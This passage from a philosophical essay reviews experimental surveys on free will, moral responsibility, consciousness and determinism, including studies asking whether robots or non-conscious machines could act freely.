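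In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty, because he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off to report Jim, but when two men ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect him. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise anyway, because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he acts on this even though his conscious judgement opposes it.

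Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher all deny that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house on Saturday, and the promise never crosses his mind. He didn't choose to forget, but the friend may fairly complain that he did not care enough to remember. Smith argues that what we notice and remember depends partly on what we think important, so a lapse can express an attitude. Sher describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there, and forgets the dog for hours. Sher holds her responsible even if she loves the dog, because her own psychology produced the lapse and she fell below a standard she should have met.

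Levy's thesis can accommodate Huck more easily than it may seem. Huck thinks that protecting Jim is wrong, but he is aware that Jim trusts him and will lose his freedom if he tells the truth. These facts make the lie a good act, even if Huck does not recognise them as moral reasons. Whether his awareness of them is enough depends on how strictly we read Levy's requirement that people be conscious of such facts under an appropriate description.

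Levy has to excuse the man who forgot his promise unless the man did something blameworthy earlier, such as not writing the date down when he knew his memory was poor. Many people would blame him even without an earlier fault, but forgetting is unreliable evidence of indifference. People forget their own anniversaries and leave behind things they treasure, and nobody would resent the man if a head injury had made him forget.

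King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, also deny that the main psychological causes of an action must be conscious for the agent to be responsible. They accept that consciousness is relevant, since "I didn't see you there" is a familiar excuse for bumping into someone. Levy's *A role for consciousness after all* replies to a paper in which King and Carruthers argue that we are never conscious of our propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and that theories of responsibility should allow for this. Levy thinks their evidence need not worry philosophers. It seems to pose little threat to his own thesis, which requires awareness of facts about the act, such as that someone is standing in the way, rather than awareness of the attitudes behind it.

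All these examples concern conscious people who are unaware of something in particular. Nahmias and colleagues think it is unclear whether Arpaly, Smith and Sher would hold a creature with no experiences responsible for anything. The friend's complaint assumes that the man was capable of caring about the move. If caring requires feeling, people could be responsible for unconscious lapses even if a creature with no experiences could not be responsible for anything.

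### Robots that only appear to feel pain

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall ran two studies to find out which of these connections ordinary people make. In the first, 324 students at Georgia State University read about either humanoid robots or humans doing the same things. Taylor gets a hand caught in a car door, yells, and guards the hand. Kelly frees a dog's trapped paw and pats its head, and Ryan hesitates between two breakfast cereals. Participants rated statements about these characters from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the answers into scales for free will, responsibility, emotions, sensations, reasoning and understanding other minds. The robots scored lower than the humans on every scale, even reasoning, although they behaved identically.

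The researchers also told some readers that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had given the robots everything they needed in advance. This made no significant difference to any rating in either study. That is surprising if people judge free will by the capacity to adjust. But the pre-programmed robots also behaved appropriately in any situation, so readers had little reason to think them less flexible. They may instead have assumed that all robots are fully programmed, whatever the story said.

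In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 278 students to read one of two descriptions of the robots. Half read that the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions". The others read that the robots process information so that they can do everything humans do, and in just the same ways, but only appear to feel pain, see colours and experience emotions.

Describing the robots as conscious raised their free will ratings by 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). It made no significant difference to ratings of responsibility, reasoning or the understanding of other minds. It also raised ratings of emotions and sensations, and the researchers used mediation analysis to test which of these accounted for the effect on free will.

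| What readers thought the robots had | Increase when the robots were conscious | Increase in free will for each point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral emotions, such as guilt and pride | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and happiness | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations, such as the smell of food | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is nearly the whole effect. The description changed beliefs about sensations most, but these beliefs had almost no connection with free will once the analysis accounted for emotions. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that emotions fully explain the effect of consciousness, and take this to support their argument.

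### Why the effect was so much larger for Sal

Partial eta squared for consciousness was 0.34 in Sal's case. For the robots, it was 0.014, calculated from the reported test result as 3.89 / (3.89 + 274). Shepherd's description therefore accounted for about 34% of the relevant variation in ratings, and the description used for the robots accounted for about 1.4%.

The clearest difference in wording is that Sal's description includes a clause about conscious deliberation, which may have led Shepherd's readers to doubt that Sal made a choice at all. The robots' description has no such clause and says they carry out human behaviour in the same ways as humans.

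The questions differed too. Shepherd asked whether one character, who had just stolen or returned a wallet, acted of his own free will. Nahmias and colleagues combined eight statements about robots in general, including one about whether the robots or their programmers were in control. Someone who thinks programmers are always in control would give a low rating whatever the robots felt.

Many readers may also not have believed the description. They were told explicitly that the robots were conscious, yet this raised ratings of the robots' sensations by less than a point. If readers doubted that the robots could feel, their answers can't show how much feeling would matter to them if they were sure of it. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that experience hardly matters.

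The researchers tried a third description, in which the robots had experiences that did not affect their behaviour. Answers did not differ significantly from those about the ordinary conscious robots. Taken at face value, this suggests that people care whether an agent has experiences and not what the experiences do, which conflicts with Shepherd's emphasis on conscious causes. But Nahmias and colleagues think readers probably did not grasp the idea, and left these answers out of their main analysis.

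### How far the emotion result can be trusted

The data are too imprecise to establish "full mediation." After the analysis accounted for emotions and sensations, the remaining effect of consciousness was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.26. The total effect was only 0.31, so the data are compatible with most of it being unrelated to emotions.

The contrast between emotions and sensations is also uncertain. The reported statistics give a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.37 for the link between basic emotions and free will, and about −0.06 to 0.14 for the link between sensations and free will. These intervals overlap, so the two links could be equally strong. The evidence for moral emotions is better, with an interval of about 0.19 to 0.55.

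The choice of items also limits what the study shows. The four statements about sensations concerned music, art, the smell of food and the softness of a blanket. None was about pain, and the statement that the robots can suffer belonged to the scale for basic emotions. The study therefore suggests that people don't think free will requires sensations like these, but they may still think it requires the capacity to be hurt.

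The analysis did not compare reasoning with emotion, because it included only ratings that changed with the robot's description, and ratings of reasoning did not change. It shows only that reasoning did not explain this difference between conscious and non-conscious robots. People may still care a great deal about reasoning when they judge free will.

As with any mediation analysis, the influence could also run in the opposite direction. A student who had already decided that the robots were free might infer that they could feel guilt, since guilt makes most sense in someone who could have behaved better. The effect of determinism in Björnsson and Shepherd's experiments suggests that people do make such inferences.

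### Aliens and duplicates

Describing an agent's emotions separately from its other capacities would give better evidence than mediation analysis. *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, 2019) describes further scenarios in which robots or aliens have or lack conscious sensations, conscious emotions, or language and intelligence. According to Conscious Entities, people gave most weight to conscious experience, especially emotion, and less to neutral cognitive processing. Using aliens helps because most people seem to assume that robots are neither conscious nor free, but tend to assume that aliens are both.

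Sytsma and Snater found a different pattern when they asked people about android and physical copies of themselves. Each participant rated how likely the copy was to have 25 abilities and other features, including free will. They then ran four versions of cluster analysis, which groups items that people rate similarly. All four versions grouped free will with being conscious, being self-conscious and being aware of oneself. Having emotions and having moods formed a separate close pair, and only one version gave much sign that this pair was close to the group containing free will.

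This fits Sytsma and Snater's view that the ordinary idea of consciousness is mostly about being awake, aware and in control. It is also closer to Levy's emphasis on awareness than to the idea that free agents must have feelings. But cluster analysis only shows which ratings go together. People might rate self-awareness and free will similarly because they think one requires the other, or because both sound like advanced abilities that a copy might lack.

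The two results may not conflict, because the studies asked different questions. Participants who imagined a copy of themselves probably started with a complete person and considered what might be missing, while those who read about robots started with a machine and considered what had been added. To test awareness and feeling separately, researchers could describe one alien that grieves and feels fear but has no idea of itself as an agent, and another that knows what it is doing and why but feels nothing about it.

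## Whether these survey answers can be trusted, and what they are evidence for

A survey about Sal or the robots is informative only if people imagine the case the researchers described. A reader who imagines that Sal has feelings anyway, or that he lacks the power to choose as well as feelings, is judging a different machine. Researchers have argued for twenty years about similar mistakes in surveys on determinism, and much of what they have learned also applies to surveys on consciousness.

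### Jeremy, Jill and the twins

Many incompatibilists regard their view as common sense. Robert Kane wrote that ordinary people start out believing it and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) tested this by asking students who had never studied the problem to imagine a supercomputer that can predict the future from all the laws of nature and the present state of everything in the world. In 2150 the computer calculates that Jeremy Hall, who will be born twenty years later, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does.

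Most of the students thought this was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it anyway. In other versions, Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) added two more stories. In one, Jill steals a necklace in a universe that begins again and again and always goes the same way. In the other, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's values. A selfish family adopts Fred and a kind one adopts his identical twin Barney, and years later each finds a wallet containing $1,000.

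| Story | Acted of his or her own free will | Deserves blame or praise |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | Not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

If ordinary people start out as incompatibilists, most of these numbers should be below 50%, and none of them is.

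Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, where they completely cause everything except human decisions. More than 90% of the students they surveyed thought that our universe is more like B. Some of the students then read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill is fully morally responsible. Others, who read about no particular person, were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no.

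The length of the description may account for part of the gap, since only 50% held Bill responsible when his crime took up a single sentence. But Nichols and Knobe suspected that most of the gap came from anger. They proposed that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but fail to apply it when a crime is horrible enough. When they tested this with two men in Universe A, 64% of participants said that a rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% said so of a man who cheats on his taxes.

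That result has not held up well. In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova reports that he and Adam Feltz pooled all known attempts to repeat it and found a very small difference. He and others also questioned patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions. The patients held people in particular stories responsible about as often as healthy participants did. But the gap between the abstract question and the story about Bill has reappeared in several countries, so it needs another explanation.

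### Thinking that decisions make no difference

Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias proposed that many people confuse determinism with bypassing, and think that in a deterministic world a thief's decision to take a wallet would make no difference to whether he took it. Anyone who thinks this will naturally deny that the thief is free, and compatibilists would agree that nobody is free if decisions don't affect what people do.

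An earlier experiment by Nahmias suggested this explanation. Some participants read about a planet where psychologists have discovered that people's thoughts, desires and plans completely cause their decisions, and that earlier events completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. Of these participants, 72% said the inhabitants could act of their own free will. Other participants read that neuroscientists had discovered that brain processes completely cause decisions, and that earlier events completely cause those processes. Only 18% of them said the inhabitants could act of their own free will. The two planets are equally deterministic, but the second description doesn't mention what anyone thinks or wants.

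Murray and Nahmias then asked people how much they agreed that wants, beliefs and decisions make no difference to what anyone does in the universe described. People agreed more after some stories than after others, and these differences in agreement fully accounted for the differences in how much free will and responsibility they attributed. Bill's story mentions his motive, which may be why fewer of its readers thought that wants had no effect.

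The explanation has the weakness of all mediation analyses, which is that the same ratings can fit more than one causal order. David Rose and Shaun Nichols found that the ratings fitted the opposite order better, in which people first deny free will and then infer that decisions do nothing. Cova replies that this comparison can't be trusted when one of the ratings is a poor measure of what people think. He simulated data in which beliefs about bypassing caused judgements of free will, and when he made the measure of those beliefs less accurate, the same kind of software selected the wrong order.

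Gunnar Björnsson pointed out that participants who agreed that a person's wants have no effect were slightly more likely to agree that earlier events work *through* what the person wants, although the two statements seem to contradict each other. Cova thinks people take "what he wants" to mean what he really wants. In Cova's own experiment, a neuroscientist gets Bill to kill someone by taking control of his body, by giving him an irresistible urge, or by paying him. In the versions where Bill hated the victim anyway, agreement that his wants and decisions had no effect averaged 1.85 for the controlled body, 1.13 for the urge and −1.44 for the money, on a scale from −3 to 3. People therefore tended to say that Bill's wants had no effect even when the urge, which is itself a desire, made him kill.

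This means the statements are no longer contradictory, but it also makes it less clear that the people who agree with them are confused. If someone thinks that nobody's wants are really their own in a deterministic world, an incompatibilist could welcome that as a good statement of the problem.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that these answers, though strange, are sincere opinions. People who say that a human being's actions in a deterministic universe would not depend on her beliefs also say that a computer's output would depend on its data and code. They evidently understand that something can have causes and still have effects, but they don't think human action works like that.

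### Resisting a steak

Bear and Knobe (2015), in *What Do People Find Incompatible With Causal Determinism?*, studied which kinds of behaviour people think determinism rules out. Each of 450 online participants read about Universe A and rated, from 1 to 7, whether people there could do one thing. The average ratings were 6.13 for riding bicycles, 6.06 for falling in love and 5.40 for composing complicated music, but 3.69 for thinking twice about doing something immoral and 2.86 for having the willpower to resist a steak.

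The researchers first suspected that people were ruling out whatever seems to need a soul, a human mind or careful reasoning, but none of these predicted the ratings well. For example, people thought that solving a complicated maths problem was possible in Universe A but impulsively shoplifting was not. Whether a behaviour seemed to go with the flow or break away from it predicted the ratings better. Continuing to use heroin despite efforts to stop got 5.93, while staying home from a party to study got 3.13. Both mental effort and acting on a whim made behaviour seem more active, which explains how the steak and the shoplifting could get similar ratings.

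How active a behaviour seemed correlated at −0.46 with how possible people thought it was, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Only about 15 people rated each behaviour, and the averages for single items are unreliable. For example, leaving a spouse unexpectedly for someone else scored 3.69 in one experiment and 5.75 in the next.

Even so, the pattern matters for theories of control. If people think that nobody in Universe A could resist a steak, they think determinism takes away self-control. They would then deny that anyone there is free even if they believed that free will is just behavioural control. Their answers therefore can't show that free will requires more than behavioural control, though they may show that they misunderstand determinism.

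### Putting chance back into the story

People who call Jeremy free may have misread the story in the opposite way, by assuming there is a chance he will do something else. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, call this error intrusion. All readers add details to a story, but in intrusion the added detail contradicts the story.

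In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) tested whether people read indeterminism into the stories about the supercomputer and the repeating universe. They asked 1,296 online participants to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that Jeremy would act differently from how the computer predicted or from how he acted every other time. In some versions a robot took Jeremy's place, and others mentioned no particular act. Half of those who read about a particular act gave an answer above zero, as did 64% of those who read an abstract version. Among those who read about a human and put the chance at zero, 39% called him free.

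The researchers conclude that the original surveys are not reliable evidence that people are compatibilists. Cova re-analysed their data and drew a milder conclusion. Counting only people who put the chance at zero removes intrusion. Among those of them who read about a human performing a particular act, answers about free will were close to evenly split, with 48% agreeing that the person acted of his own free will and 39% disagreeing. But 62% agreed that he was fully morally responsible, and only 24% disagreed.

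Requiring an answer of zero may also have been too strict. The scale's lower end was labelled "very unlikely", not "impossible", so someone who fully trusted the computer could reasonably have put the slider at 2. In the researchers' analysis, the ratings fitted best if people first judged Jeremy free and then inferred that he might surprise the computer. This order would suggest that people connect freedom with chance, but not that they called him free because they had misread the story.

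How a story presents determinism affects whether people accept it. Thibaut Giraud and Cova asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine being stuck in a time loop, and 72.5% said that the other people in the loop would always repeat the same behaviour unless someone intervened. Of these, 79% thought that a man who kills his neighbour in every loop acts freely, and 91% thought him morally responsible. This is the best evidence so far that many people who accept determinism are still willing to call someone free. (The man could easily be talked out of it. But the figures were much the same for another killer who could not.)

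Different people may also be answering different questions. *Freedom From What?* reports evidence that people who deny freedom in a deterministic story are thinking about freedom from determination, and hypothesizes that those who assert it are thinking about freedom from constraint. In *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves used stories stressing that a determined person could have acted differently only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. Answers then became largely incompatibilist.

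In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, 81% of 585 participants misinterpreted determinism in at least one way. Some thought it means that mental states have no effect on what people do (bypassing) or that it means fate, and others thought it leaves people able to do otherwise with everything else the same (intrusion). These errors may not matter equally. In a large survey in Japan, Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono found that bypassing had a significant influence on people's answers and intrusion a limited one.

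Sam Murray, who has worked with Nadelhoffer, replied to Knobe that people may have no concept of determinism to study. In one of Murray's studies, a fair number of participants agreed both that someone would do a thing no matter what and that, with everything before his decision exactly the same, there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to. Knobe thinks people contradict themselves because they feel pulled both ways. In *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026), he defends this view for philosophical problems in general, though he calls the evidence indirect and inconclusive. If he is right, a 60–40 split may not mean that there are two camps with different concepts of free will. Most people could have both intuitions and settle on one because they have to choose one on the survey.

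### Holding "not conscious" fixed

Both errors have counterparts in studies of consciousness. Some readers may imagine that a machine has feelings even though the story says it has none, just as some readers of the punch story imagined that Jim was aware of Larry. Others may take "not conscious" to mean that nothing in the machine really deliberates or decides. The first error raises free will ratings for the non-conscious machine and the second lowers them, so an average can hide both.

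The non-conscious Sal received an average rating of 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 6. Suppose that readers who imagined he had feelings anyway gave him 5, roughly what the conscious Sal received, and that readers who thought he made no choices gave him 1.5. If we also assume what share of readers fell into each group, we can calculate the average rating from everyone else and see how much these two groups could have affected the result.

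| Imagine that he has feelings | Think that he makes no choices | Average needed from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 60% | 5.2 |

The published average is consistent with both rows. In the top row, the people who understood the story think Sal is not free, and consciousness matters a great deal to their judgment. In the bottom row, they think he is about as free as a conscious machine.

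Discarding readers who give wrong answers about whether Sal feels anything or whether he chooses can introduce a new distortion. If some people first judge Sal free and then infer that he must feel something, discarding them removes people because they called him free. Those who remain would then seem less willing to call an unconscious agent free than people really are. It is safer to report the results both with and without these readers, and to try several descriptions of Sal.

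People may find it harder to imagine a machine without feelings than a universe without chance. Knobe points out that when Sytsma and Snater asked people whether an android copy of themselves would feel pain, many strongly agreed and many strongly disagreed. Telling readers that a machine feels nothing therefore contradicts what many of them would otherwise assume about a machine that behaves like a person. The survey doesn't show that readers ignore a clear statement of this kind, because Sytsma and Snater didn't specify whether the copy could feel pain.

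Bear and Knobe's method could help here. Participants could read about a machine without experiences and say which of many things it could do, such as solve an equation, fall in love, change its mind or resist a temptation. Most people would presumably rule out falling in love. If they also ruled out resisting a temptation, that would be good evidence that they deny the machine free will at least partly because they think it lacks self-control.

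### Whether people want someone to blame

Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, argue that better descriptions won't solve the problem, because people want to keep holding each other responsible and adjust their answers to allow it. In one of their seven studies, participants who considered that our universe might be deterministic gave more compatibilist answers. In another, participants gave fewer compatibilist answers after reading that responsibility could survive without free will, so that responsibility depended less on their answers. Participants also said that immaterial souls are compatible with scientific determinism, especially if they believed in souls, which suggests that they were protecting their beliefs more than applying a theory of compatibility.

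Clark and colleagues find the same motive, the wish to blame, in the first survey about Jeremy. The computer's prediction was equally certain in each case, but 67% of people said that he could have chosen not to rob the bank, while only 38% said that he could have chosen not to save the child and 43% that he could have chosen not to go jogging. Yet which of these he did made no significant difference to how many people said that he acted of his own free will. If the wish to blame affected people's answers, it affected their answers to some questions much more than to others.

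In 2014, Clark and other colleagues had made the stronger claim that thinking about a wrongdoer increases people's belief in free will for everyone. Andrew Monroe and Dominic Ysidron tried three times to repeat this result and failed. Clark and others responded in 2021 with new experiments and a pooled analysis of existing ones. They found a modest effect on how much free will people attribute to the wrongdoer and a smaller effect on their general belief in free will. Wrongdoing can therefore probably raise ratings somewhat, but this effect probably doesn't explain most of the survey findings.

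This is a smaller worry for the studies of consciousness. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no difference to his rating, so a wish to blame a thief can't explain the two-point gap between the conscious and non-conscious versions. Readers also have less at stake, because they lose nothing if an imaginary machine isn't free, whereas determinism may rule out their own free will. The worry would be much greater for a survey that told people their own conscious thoughts cause nothing.

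### What people assume about robots

People seem to accept more readily that a robot's behaviour is determined, but they also attribute less free will to robots than to human beings. In the study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, they attributed much less free will to a robot than to a human being, Jeremy, when both did exactly the same thing in the same deterministic world. Whether the agent was a robot or a human being had a larger effect (partial eta squared 0.30) than which of the two deterministic stories people read (0.08). People also thought the robot less likely to depart from what it was bound to do. John Turri had similarly found that people think human beings can resist causes that would make a robot's behaviour inevitable.

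If people rate a robot as less free than a person, they may be reacting to its lack of feeling, to its programming or to an assumption that it can't do otherwise. Comparing a conscious robot with a non-conscious one, as Shepherd did and as Nahmias, Allen and Loveall did, is much better because both are robots. But people who read that a robot really feels pain may also think of it as more like a human being, and therefore as less bound by its program. Researchers could check this by asking readers of each version how likely the robot is to do something other than what its programming and situation lead to.

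### If the answers were reliable

Suppose researchers solved these problems and found that most people who fully understood the case still denied that the non-conscious machine had free will. How strongly this would count against a theory like List's depends on what ordinary intuitions can prove.

Cova describes a strong view on which widely shared intuitions determine what the free will debate is about. On this view, if competent speakers consistently refuse to call anything without experience free, then List's three conditions describe something other than free will, perhaps "flexible agency". List could still study it, and might find it more interesting than free will, but he could not say that a philosophical zombie has free will.

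Even on this view, we would need to know why people refused. People once classed whales as fish, and they were wrong about whales without meaning something different by "fish". Similarly, people may deny that the machine is free because they believe nothing can choose without experience. They could then share List's idea of free will but disagree with him about what machines can do. And if Knobe is right that most people's intuitions conflict, or Murray is right that people have no settled idea on some of these matters, ordinary use may not give "free will" a single meaning.

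Cova defines free will as the control that moral responsibility requires, so where people's judgements of free will and responsibility differ, he trusts the ones about responsibility. By that rule, the robot study by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall slightly favours theories that leave consciousness out, since describing the robots as conscious did not significantly affect how much responsibility people attributed to them. This evidence is weak because many readers seem to have doubted the description. The rule is also hard to apply to machines, since people sometimes call a thing responsible when they mean only that it caused something.

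On a more moderate view, intuitions are evidence that other evidence can outweigh. In their 2006 paper, Nahmias and colleagues say that a theory that fits people's judgements has "squatter's rights", while one that conflicts with them must make up for it with other advantages. How much an intuition counts then depends on where it comes from. If anger produced people's judgements about Bill, Nichols and Knobe would give those judgements little weight. They add that even a calm judgement can come from correctly applying a faulty rule, as many psychologists think happens when people estimate probabilities.

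A defender of List could try to explain the intuition away in the same way. The flexible agents people deal with every day are humans and other animals, nearly all of which appear to have feelings. A lack of feeling has therefore been a good sign of a lack of control, and people may still rely on that sign when an agent is described as having control but no feelings. This guess is reasonable, but it needs testing, because one could invent a similar explanation for almost any intuition.

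The 2006 paper also argues that the more a theory requires for free will, the more support it needs. Incompatibilists require indeterminism as well as ordinary powers of choice, and if common sense doesn't support that extra condition, it is hard to see why anyone should accept it. By the same reasoning, a theory that requires both control and consciousness needs more support than one that requires control alone, and evidence that ordinary people don't care about consciousness would weaken it more. Nahmias later defended a consciousness requirement, but he doesn't rely on surveys alone. He also argues that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing.

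Manuel Vargas would revise the ordinary concept if it requires something that doesn't exist. The new concept must still serve the purposes that made the old one worth having. Physicists did something similar with atoms, which were supposed to be indivisible. When they discovered that atoms have parts, they dropped that requirement and kept the word.

For a revisionist, a survey showing that people require consciousness would describe our current concept, and we could still decide to drop the requirement. Nahmias and colleagues think it is easier to justify making a concept less demanding than making it more demanding. Cova makes a related point about the origin of our intuitions. He thinks that practices of holding people responsible developed because they help regulate social life, and he can't see how requiring undetermined choices would help. If the purpose of blame is to change conduct,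 one could say the same about requiring experience, since a large enough fine would stop the café machine from taking another wallet.

But blame may have other purposes. People also use it to decide who deserves to suffer for what they did, which makes little sense for a machine that cannot suffer. A victim may want the wrongdoer to feel sorry, which requires feelings. And a being without feelings may be unable to show the ill will that matters to desert in Vargas's own account. A revisionist who thinks these purposes worth keeping would have reason to make consciousness a condition of blame, even if surveys found that most people didn't require it.
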